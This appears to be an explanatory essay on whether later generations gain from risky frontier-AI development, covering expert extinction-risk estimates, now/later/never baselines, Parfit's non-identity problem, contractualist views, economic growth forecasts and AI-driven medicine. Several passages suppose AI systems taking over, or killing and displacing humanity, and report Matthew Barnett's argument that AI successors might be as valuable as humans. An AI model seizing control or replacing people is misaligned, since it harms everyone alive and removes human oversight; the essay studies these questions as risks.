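# Do Future People Gain from the Gamble on Frontier AI?

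## The question and the terms it turns on

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Several companies doing this work hope to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, says this is the whole field's aim and that nobody knows how to do it safely. Many researchers share at least part of his worry and think the attempt could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

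Such a catastrophe would harm people alive today and, in some sense, everyone who might have come after them. In *where i am donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens (2024) argues that "bringing AI sooner only benefits the current generation, but extinction harms all future generations." He was answering people who want advanced AI as soon as possible because each year of delay means a year of lost benefits. He thinks haste makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe very low (he suggests under 0.1%) or who cares very little about future generations. He adds that you can agree with him if you give significant weight to people not yet born, even if you don't think the far future matters more than everything else.

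That idea can easily lead to a broader one, the no-gain premise, which is that later generations bear the risk of AI development and gain nothing from it. The premise can mean two things.

- Later generations gain nothing from advanced AI.
- Later generations gain nothing from having advanced AI sooner.

The claim about timing can be true even if the claim about AI itself is badly wrong. Suppose AI leads to a cure for dementia in 2040 on a fast path and in 2060 on a slow one. Someone born in 2100 grows up with the cure either way, so she gains a lot from the AI but nothing from its arriving sooner. A patient in 2045 gains from both. Dickens accepts only the claim about timing. He writes in the same passage that AI could be the best thing that has ever happened, and that it could still be that in 10, 20 or 100 years. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*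 (2026) take a compatible position, that AI could help create a "dramatically better future" and that the world may need the option to buy time on the way there.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because developers have begun to decide in public how fast to go. On November 30 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass people, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

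The gamble is on the transition, the period in which AI comes to do most of the cognitive work that people now do. A transition succeeds if it causes no existential catastrophe, even if most later people get only a small share of the benefits. Delay means reaching or deploying a given level of AI capability later than would otherwise happen. Unlike a decision never to build, a delay ends.

### How large experts think the risk is

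Estimates of the risk vary widely. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Their answers ranged from "low" to 60–80%, and some said nobody knows enough to give a figure, according to Omni's *Forskare är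 splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

None of these numbers comes from a measured frequency. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that people mean different things by "doom". The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Such a catastrophe need not be existential, because humanity could recover from it, and the definition leaves out existential outcomes in which nobody dies, such as a permanent loss of control over the future. AI Impacts got replies from about 10% of the people it invited, and it suspects that its sample has too few researchers from the frontier companies. Some people at those companies are very worried, including Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values. He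 puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, according to TVW.

A fair comparison of fast and slow AI progress needs the risk of reaching the same capability at two different dates. The institute's figures, 2% for slow progress and 10% for fast, don't quite provide that, because in the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and the forecast stops at 2100. Some of the gap between the two figures may therefore be risk that slow progress delays past the end of the century.

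### Now, later or never

Whether somebody gains from a choice depends on the baseline, the alternative you compare the outcome with. We could build AI now, build it later, or never build it, and each option can serve as the baseline for the others.

In this example with made-up numbers, a successful transition is worth 100 to later people, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI is worth 10. Building now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and building later, after more work on safety, carries a 4% risk. An option's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability, so the expected value of building now is 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 = 90, and that of building later is 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × 0 = 96.

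| Option | Risk of catastrophe from AI | Expected value for later people | What "now" gives them by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10% | 90 | – |
| Build later | 4% | 96 | 6 less |
| Never build | none | 10 | 80 more |

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. They still show that later people can gain a great deal from "now" compared with "never" and lose from "now" compared with "later". Two people who agree on every number may therefore disagree about whether later people gain from the gamble, because one compares "now" with "never" and the other compares it with "later".

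*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives an example in which the alternative to acting now is acting later. A taxi driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Even if the trip is very important, the jump gains only five minutes, because the passengers can still make the trip after the ship has passed. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, admits that a new AI model could do vastly more good than saving five minutes. But he points out that the potential losses are also vastly greater, and that nobody has reliable probabilities for them.

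Häggström also reports an argument that compares AI with "never". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2% before seeing good enough reason to halt AI development, because he thinks plenty of other things threaten humanity anyway and AI might save us from them. He is right that "never" isn't safe. In a world of slow AI progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey attributes only about 30% of the total risk of global catastrophe to AI, so most of the risk would remain without it. The 10 for "never" in the example has to include both the remaining risk and the benefits people would miss without the technology.

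The comparison depends heavily on that 10, though. With "never" at 10, building now beats it at any risk below 90%. But a person who cared only about expected value for later people, and who refused any risk above the 2% limit, would have to put a future without advanced AI at 98 on the same scale. Both "now" and "later" would then be worse than "never". Aaronson may not be reasoning this way, since he may give extra weight to the people alive today or distrust expected values when everything is at stake. So a comparison with "never" settles very little until someone defends a figure for the world without advanced AI.

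The risk in the example also has to cover the whole transition. Häggström warns against applying an acceptable level of risk to one product release at a time, because every later model and every competitor's models would then get the same allowance. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of getting through 35 of them would be slightly under one half.

The comparison with "later" is also fragile, because the example assumes that waiting does later people no harm and that it lowers the risk. If a delay permanently destroyed more than about 6% of the value of success, "later" would fall below 90 and haste would be better for later people. The same would happen if a slower path turned out to be riskier than the fast one. "Later" could also turn into "never". Dickens considers the objection that rules to slow AI might be nearly impossible to lift even after someone had solved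 the safety problem. He calls this a real concern, but thinks the trade worth making and doubts that excessive rules could last for something like a thousand years. In the example, if a delay has a probability q of becoming permanent, its expected value is 96(1 − q) + 10q. This drops to 90 when q is about 7%, which would cancel the whole advantage of waiting. That threshold depends on the low value for "never", and would rise to about 13% if "never" were worth 50 instead of 10.

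People easily confuse the two comparisons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on November 30 that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because AI has great benefits. Lifland (2026) quotes the line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and negotiate an international slowdown. The benefits of AI are a good reason not to stop forever, but they count against a pause only to the extent that waiting would lose some of them. Amodei gave two other reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that it is possible to build AI safely. For later generations, the case against a pause has to rest mostly on those two reasons, because they concern how large the risk would be with and without a pause.

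Economists and philosophers can judge whether people gain from a risky choice ex ante, by their prospects before the risk resolves, or ex post, by how things turn out for them. Building now is worth 90 to later people ex ante, but nobody ever receives 90 ex post, since the outcome is either 100 or 0. People living after a successful fast transition could say that they had gained from the gamble, and compared with "never" they would be right. Compared with "later", they would usually have gained nothing from going faster, because the slow path would probably have succeeded too.

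"Usually" allows for exceptions. Suppose that success on the fast path and success on the slow path are independent. Then both succeed in 86.4% of cases and both fail in 0.4%. In 9.6% of cases haste ruins a future that delay would have saved, and in 3.6% haste succeeds where delay would have failed, perhaps because a more reckless developer took the lead in the meantime. Later people in that 3.6% do gain from the hurry. In reality the two paths would share many dangers, such as a safety problem too hard for anyone to solve, which would shrink both of the last two groups. The claim that posterity gains nothing from having AI sooner is therefore too strong, even in an example that favours waiting. The defensible version is the ex ante claim that, before anyone knows how the risk will resolve, haste on balance worsens the prospects of later people.

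Even that version assumes a definite group of later people whose prospects go up or down. The choice between "now", "later" and "never" would also affect who is born, and it is unclear whether a choice can make people better or worse off if they would not exist without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

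## Whether future people can gain or lose from the choice

The problem starts with the fact that you grew from one particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child at another time, that child would have been someone else. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) makes a cautious version of this claim that few people would dispute. He says that if your parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later than they did, you would never have existed.

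Small events can change when people conceive. Parfit's earlier paper, *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The pace of AI would have a much larger effect. If AI takes over a profession in 2030 instead of 2045, people train for other jobs, move to other cities, meet other partners and have their children in different years. Those children then grow up and meet different people. Parfit compares the spread to ripples in a pool. He thinks that after one or two centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy, and he asks how many of us could truly claim that we would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars.

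A woman born in 2100 might grow up with a cure for dementia on either the fast path or the slow one, but different women would be born on each path. Neither woman gains or loses from the pace in the ordinary sense, because neither would have existed at the other pace. By contrast, a child who is five today already exists, and a fast path could cure her or kill her. The puzzle concerns people born late enough that their existence depends on the choice, and their share of the population would grow over the decades.

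### A policy that kills people and is worse for none of them

Parfit's best-known example about risk is the Risky Policy in *Reasons and Persons*, which Kumar (2018) quotes in full in *Risking Future Generations*. A community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. It chooses the one that gives a somewhat higher standard of living over the next century but involves burying nuclear waste where earthquakes might happen in the distant future. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people born afterwards get an incurable disease that has no effects until it kills them at about 40. Their lives are still worth living.

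If the community had chosen the safe policy, different people would have been born. The choice was therefore not worse for the people it killed, unless a good life that ends at 40 is worse than no life. Parfit contrasts this with a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. The same people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so he made things worse for them. Both choices look objectionable, but we can explain why by pointing to people who would otherwise have been better off only in the technician's case. The non-identity problem is to explain what makes the community's choice objectionable.

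Like the Risky Policy, a gamble on frontier AI offers early benefits and creates a danger that may fall on people who owe their existence to the choice. But the Risky Policy leaves many people alive to suffer its effects, and an AI catastrophe might not. We therefore need to distinguish three bad outcomes.

- Extinction kills everyone alive at the time. No later people exist, so no later person suffers it.
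- In a bad survival, people go on being born, into lives so wretched that they are worse than no life at all. This outcome has victims on almost any view.
- In a merely poorer future, later people live well, though less well than the different people who would have lived after a better transition.

The deaths in the Risky Policy fall somewhere between a bad survival and a poorer future, since the people killed have lives worth living but a disaster cuts them short. An extinction would also have victims in this position unless it came early. If AI killed everyone in 2200, for example, nearly all the dead would be people whose existence depended on today's choices.

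### Four ways to count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. People who hold such a view disagree about whether causing someone to exist, with a life worth living, benefits that person. Parfit thinks either answer is reasonable, so the table treats them as two views. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better because it contains more or better lives, even if nobody in it is better off than they would have been. On a view based on rights or complaints, what matters is whether anyone could object to how the people who made the choice treated them.

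The table gives the results for people whose existence depends on the choice. It leaves out everyone alive today, whom extinction would harm on all four views.

| View | Fast path succeeds | Early extinction | Bad survival | Good but poorer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting, existence cannot benefit | No gain | No loss | Loss, on most versions | No gain or loss |
| Person-affecting, existence can benefit | Gain | No loss | Loss | Gain |
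| Impersonal | Good outcome | Very bad outcome, if extra good lives make a future better | Bad outcome | Worse than the richer future |
| Rights or complaints | No complaint, unless the path also risked bad lives | No complaint, on most versions | Complaint | Usually no complaint |

If existence cannot benefit anyone, the no-gain premise is half right. Later generations gain nothing from a successful fast transition, because they would not otherwise have been worse off. But early extinction doesn't harm them either, and Dickens's remark that extinction "harms all future generations" can't be literally true if no future generations follow it. Whether the gamble is justified would then depend mostly on the interests of people who are alive or will be born in any case. The exception is if humanity survives in a bad condition, because most people who hold this view still think that creating miserable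 lives counts against a choice.

### A gamble with only winners

The results are stranger if existence can be a benefit. Parfit accepts that on this view the Risky Policy benefits even the people it kills. Unlike that policy, a gamble on extinction harms no later people. If the fast path succeeds, billions of people owe good lives to it, and if it fails, no later people exist. Later people can therefore only benefit from the gamble, so the no-gain premise seems to be the reverse of the truth.

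The claim that future people can gain from the gamble but can't lose is hard to believe once you vary the risk. If the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 99%, there are still no future losers, and a 1% chance remains that a great many people will gain. A method that implies no harm to posterity at any level of extinction risk can't be much of a guide to how large a risk we may take with posterity.

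The same reasoning applies to every other option. People who live after a successful slow transition owe their existence to the slow path, so they too are only beneficiaries. The same is true of people with good lives in a world that never builds advanced AI. If every option produces only beneficiaries, that fact is no reason to prefer one option over another.

To choose between the options, you have to compare the sizes of the benefits, including those people would have received under the options you reject. If the numbers in the earlier example stand for the total benefit of the lives people would live, waiting is still the better option, and the risk of extinction is a strong reason not to rush.

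Parfit himself ended up near this position. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he rejects narrow principles, under which an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody. He prefers wide principles, under which we count "existential benefits" and consider how good each possible outcome would be for the people in it. The result with only winners therefore depends on counting existence as a benefit for the people who get it but never counting its loss against a choice.

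Two of Parfit's examples make it difficult to defend the half-measure by claiming that only people who actually come to exist matter. In the first, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives him a poor start in life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited a few years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. In the second, a girl of the same age will become sterile within a year, so she can have a child only if she has one now. The effects on the two actual children are the same, yet only the first girl seems open to criticism, because she could have given a better start to a different child, who never exists.

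These cases match two of the baselines for AI. When the alternative to building advanced AI now is building it later, developers resemble the girl who could have waited. The match is looser when the alternative is never building it, because people would still have children in a world without advanced AI.

### Whoever they turn out to be

The earlier claim that haste worsens "the prospects of later people" can be read in a way that avoids the non-identity problem. "Later people" can mean whoever turns out to live later, just as "her child" can mean whichever child a girl turns out to have. Parfit allows this usage but points out that the familiar principle against making particular people worse off doesn't cover claims of this kind, so they need a different principle. He suggests that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome with the lower quality of life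 is worse.

Parfit tests how much identity matters with two medical programmes. In one, doctors test pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise leave the child with a disability. In the other, they test women who intend to conceive and tell those with a different condition to wait two months, by which time it will have passed. With either programme, 1,000 children a year are born healthy instead of disabled. Treatment in pregnancy helps particular children, whereas the advice to wait leads to different children being born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, though he admits that some people disagree. If he is right, it makes no moral difference that different people would live after a slow transition than after a fast one.

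This principle deals quite well with a poorer future, but not with extinction, because it only covers outcomes with equal numbers of people and extinction would reduce the number of future people to zero. Parfit called the general theory he still needed Theory X, and he did not claim to have found it.

A common way to fill the gap is to assume that additional good lives make the future better, which makes the stakes enormous. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite an estimate of 10¹⁴ future people if humanity stays on Earth, about 10,000 for each person alive today, though they advise treating such figures very cautiously. They also note that some views in population ethics reject the assumption, and that on those views extinction would be neutral or even positive apart from its effects on the living. An impersonal view therefore provides a fairly straightforward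 objection to a poorer future, but objecting to extinction on behalf of posterity requires a further premise that many people don't accept.

### Complaints from people nobody can name

Kumar isn't satisfied with an impersonal answer. He wants future people to have the same kind of claims that we have, because we usually think that what we owe to particular people takes priority over more general moral considerations. If only living people have such claims, it is easy to argue in the case of AI that a patient who needs a cure now comes before future people.

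He bases this on the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which you wrong someone if you treat them in a way that breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Kumar's version develops an approach he also took in *Wronging future people* (2009). In it, objections to a principle come from standpoints, which are general descriptions of people in some situation and of what they typically have reason to want, such as not dying young. Whoever later fits the description has the complaint.

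Kumar says we already think about risk in this way. A driver who speeds past you and your child wrongs you both, even if no one is hurt and he doesn't know who you are. Suppose doctors advise a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects in their child, and the couple ignore the advice. They have put their child at risk even if the child is healthy and never carried a dangerous mutation, because risk depends on the evidence people had when they chose. In the same way, the Risky Policy puts "people who will live in the further future" at risk. The people who later fit that description can blame those who chose the policy, even though they would not have existed without it.

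Applied to AI, the argument implies that later people could complain about a reckless transition that might have led to a bad survival or to a disaster like the one in the Risky Policy, even if the transition succeeded. The argument is much weaker as an objection to the risk of extinction. Kumar assumes that a standpoint does not include an interest in existing, so nobody can object from that standpoint that a policy might have prevented their existence. He also says that if nobody ever comes to fit the standpoint, choosing the Risky Policy was still wrong but wronged no one. If a gamble could end only in success or prompt extinction, later people would have no complaint on his account, and any objection would have to come from people already alive.

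Other philosophers doubt that standpoints solve even the easier cases. *Navigating Nonidentity* distinguishes two ideas that the approach has conflated: that the reasons for objecting belong to types of person, and that they belong to actual people, who have them because of their type. It argues that both are incompatible with central features of Scanlon's theory. A type of person has no life that could go badly, and an actual person with a good life seems to have little reason to reject the principle that led to it.

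Elizabeth Finneron-Burns offers a contractualist answer that relies less on types. She argues that someone could reasonably reject a principle that left them with a life barely worth living, even though that principle caused them to exist. But she doesn't think we owe any justification to merely possible people. The only reasons she accepts against extinction are the pain and death of existing people and the psychological trauma it would cause them. She doesn't count the loss of civilization or the millions of people who would never be born.

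Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in her moral theory rules out a claim to be brought into existence. If they are right, early extinction would give rise to complaints, and the corresponding entry in the table would change. It is harder to say who would hold those claims, because every path excludes countless people whom some other path would have produced, and no choice could satisfy them all.

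Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have a moral status as "expected persons", with at least some rights now. This would help a rights-based view, because future people could have an objection to a choice before they are born. But when the choice itself determines whether anyone should be expected to exist, it isn't obvious that a right not to be harmed includes a right to be brought into existence.

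Rights are also a weak basis for complaining that the future is merely poorer than it could have been. Parfit imagines people who live much better than we do, but less well than other people would have lived if we had conserved more resources. He thinks no plausible theory gives them a right to even more. He adds that people who do have a right that nobody could have fulfilled for them might waive it if they are glad to be alive.

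### What else is lost with humanity

Extinction may be terrible for reasons unrelated to harm to the unborn. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen starts by observing that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them, and he asks why that matters.

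One answer is that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts this answer with the idea that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The answer resembles the way many people think about a great work of art or a wonder of nature. You can think it would be awful to destroy such a thing without thinking that there should be as many of them as possible. On this account, the slow path in the earlier example is better simply because humanity is more likely to survive it, whether or not the unborn lose anything.

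Samuel Scheffler looks instead at the lives of people who already exist. Much of what they do, such as seeking a cure for cancer or keeping a tradition going, makes sense to them partly because they expect others to live after them. If they learned that humanity would soon end, many of these activities would seem pointless. So living people have a stake in humanity's future beyond their own survival and that of their children. The account works best for an extinction that people see coming, though even a sudden one would defeat projects meant to outlast the people working on them.

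Both accounts give strong reasons against a gamble on extinction, but neither implies that later generations would lose from it. On these accounts, extinction is bad because something valuable in itself, or something that matters to the living, would be lost. People who say that posterity bears the risk of extinction may have good reasons for alarm but describe those reasons inaccurately.

### If posterity is not human

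So far "later people" has meant human beings. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, without clear agreement on its meaning. With AI, whether a catastrophe leaves any posterity could depend on the definition.

Matthew Barnett, who opposes slowing AI down, has developed this point the furthest. Many people argue for delay by saying that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, whereas waiting would only postpone it. Barnett replies that this argument holds for an asteroid, which could leave an empty planet, but not obviously for AI, because AIs that killed or displaced humanity could build a civilization of their own. That civilization could contain a vast amount of value if the AIs were conscious or if satisfying their preferences mattered morally. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being regardless of whose it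 is, should count that value. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which he thinks people who make that case rarely admit.

Barnett expects such AIs to be less alien than people imagine. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm more than 500 million years ago, so it may not be rare in complex minds. AIs learn largely from human writing, which would probably give them many human concepts of value. Barnett also doubts that humans would do much better by utilitarian standards, because most people spend their resources on themselves and their families, not on filling the universe with happy beings.

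Critics answered that equal value is a very strong claim and that Barnett had no right to shift the burden of proof by calling its opponents speciesist. They said we don't know whether AIs would have any moral value, and that the ratio between the value of an AI civilization and that of a human one is extremely uncertain. They added that AIs would probably not care about the same things as we do, so the future would be worse by our values. Barnett asked whose values they meant, since humans disagree with each other, and said the uncertainty was symmetric because an AI civilization could turn out better as well as worse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had earlier warned against thinking of AIs as our children. He said it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and that an automated PepsiCo could also spread through the universe.

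The earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose that every catastrophe leaves AI successors behind, and that their future is worth s on average, on a scale where a successful transition is worth 100. Building now is then worth 90 + 0.1s and building later is worth 96 + 0.04s, so the advantage of waiting is 6 − 0.06s. If s is 50, the advantage shrinks from 6 to 3, and a delay that permanently reduced the value of success by about 3% would cancel it. If s is 100, the advantage disappears.

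Barnett's point about symmetric uncertainty would put the average near 100, but that isn't a natural starting point. If there is a 30% chance that the successors feel nothing and their future is worth nothing, it would have to be worth about 143 in the remaining cases for the average to reach 100. That is possible, but it needs an argument. People could also learn more about machine consciousness during a delay, so uncertainty about AI successors gives some reason to wait before risking replacement by them.

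Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive when it happened, whatever came next. But if his argument is right, we can't assume that a failed gamble leaves nobody behind. If the successors had good lives, they would be posterity of a kind, and on a view that counts existence as a benefit, they would gain from the catastrophe that killed us. If they suffered, human extinction would lead to a bad survival with nonhuman victims.

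## What a successful transition could give later generations

In the example with made-up numbers, a successful transition was worth 100 to later people and a world without advanced AI was worth 10. A gap that wide needs some justification. People who hope for a good transition mostly expect a much richer economy, much better medicine and lasting safety from existential catastrophe. But economies and medicine were improving long before AI, so later generations would probably be richer and healthier than we are even without it, and they gain from AI only what it adds to that progress.

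### Abundance

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but its workforce grows about as fast as its population, and each extra machine adds less when there are too few people to run it. AI that could do nearly all human work would remove this limit. Companies could spend their profits on more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more of them.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give two versions of this argument, the first of which includes research. They write output as Y = A × K^β, where K is all the capital in the economy (AI workers included), A is the level of technology, and β measures how strongly output responds to capital. If β is 0.7, 1% more capital produces about 0.7% more output. Some of that output pays for research, which raises A. Research has diminishing returns because new ideas get harder to find. Estimates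 for the US economy suggest that 1% more research effort eventually raises A by about 0.32%. Growth keeps speeding up if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β only has to be above 0.68.

The second version needs no new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output, as Western countries often have, would grow by more than 30% a year and double in under three years. This assumes that AI software uses computation as efficiently as the brain does. They put the odds of such explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against trusting the figure much, because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

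AI that does most of the work may not be enough for large gains, though. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to get done, so the slowest tasks, or "weak links", hold back the rest. Suppose AI did an unlimited amount of the cognitive work that now makes up a third of the US economy. The gain would depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution (how easily more of one task makes up for less of another), which is hard to measure. Total output would rise by just under a fifth at the paper's preferred value of 0.3, rise by 50% at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75.

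How much distant generations gain depends most on whether some tasks will always need a person. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Their formula implies that output would rise about 3.6 times if machines had unlimited productivity at 95% of tasks and people always did the other 5%. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines eventually did every task, growth would explode.

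When Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the record of US business as a whole, these futures look the same for the next 75 years. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. When they assume instead that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. This result is better read as the point where the model stops being usable than as a forecast. They describe their numbers as preliminary, and they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

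Forecasts for the next decade differ just as widely. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) finds published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth that range from 0.1% to 30%. The economist Daron Acemoglu's figures are near the bottom of that range. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them alongside a much more dramatic scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

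*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a high estimate by multiplying three numbers: the share of tasks AI can take over (19.9%), the productivity gain on those tasks (175%), and labour's share of costs (57%). The 175% is extrapolated from an experimental finding that each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by 8%. The calculation also assumes the mix of tasks in the economy stays the same.

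*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what three rates of AI progress would mean by 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports what economists expect if progress is rapid, a scenario they gave an average probability of 14%.

| Forecast or scenario | Period | Economic effect |
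|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | 10 years | US GDP 0.9–1.6% higher in total |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | To 2030 | GDP 1.6% higher than without AI |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change | To 2030 | GDP 8.3% higher |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change | To 2030 | GDP 32% higher |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 10 years | Productivity about 20% higher |
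| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | To 2050 | US growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.5%, so GDP 25% larger in 2050 |
| Korinek and Suh, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | 20 years to full automation | Growth rises from 2% to 18% a year |

Productivity data can't yet settle the matter. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US business outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But much of the period since 2019 came before companies had generative AI. US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup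 probably has older causes.

A small effect in 2026 is only weak evidence against a large one later, because nearly all the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios comes after 2027. *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, expects more from AI than many of his colleagues do, because it "could supercharge idea generation". In Korinek and colleagues' model, however, faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work. They think this is probably an underestimate, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

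Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward. Large gains will come only when machines can do almost everything, but an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. If he is right, people alive now would face much of the danger and later generations would get most of the wealth. The no-gain premise, read as a claim about AI itself, would then be nearly the opposite of what the economics implies. Jones has an interest to declare, since CNA's *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* reports that he now works with Anthropic's internal think tank, which also published the scenarios to 2030.

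### Medicine

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei makes the boldest well-known claim about medicine, predicting that powerful AI could compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the advances Amodei imagines, including preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. The 5–10 years begin only once AI can do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them. Results from weaker systems can therefore test only parts of the prediction.

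Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them precisely, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since many such discoveries don't depend on each other, a large number of very able AI researchers could work on them in parallel. Amodei guesses that the rate of such discoveries would rise at least tenfold.

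He concedes that cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies in humans can take years or decades. Biological data is often poor, it is hard to change one part of the body's chemistry without affecting others, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. He also says his list of likely advances isn't based on any rigorous method.

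Amodei is more hopeful about clinical trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Treatments that work very well get through faster, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID did in nine months. But researchers tested those vaccines during a pandemic, when they could count infections within weeks. Even a highly effective drug for preventing dementia or slowing ageing could need many years of trials, unless researchers found early signs that reliably predict the later benefit. Amodei hopes that AI will help to develop better animal and cell models for this purpose.

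The drug rentosertib is one of the best tests so far of what AI can do for medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease with high mortality in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target protein, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The developers' paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug. A 2026 review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, gives the usual time as 3–5 years.

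After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, the drug went into a phase 2a trial in China with 71 patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned the patients to four groups of about 18. One group took a placebo, and the others took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, for up to 12 weeks. All the patients stayed on their standard medicines.

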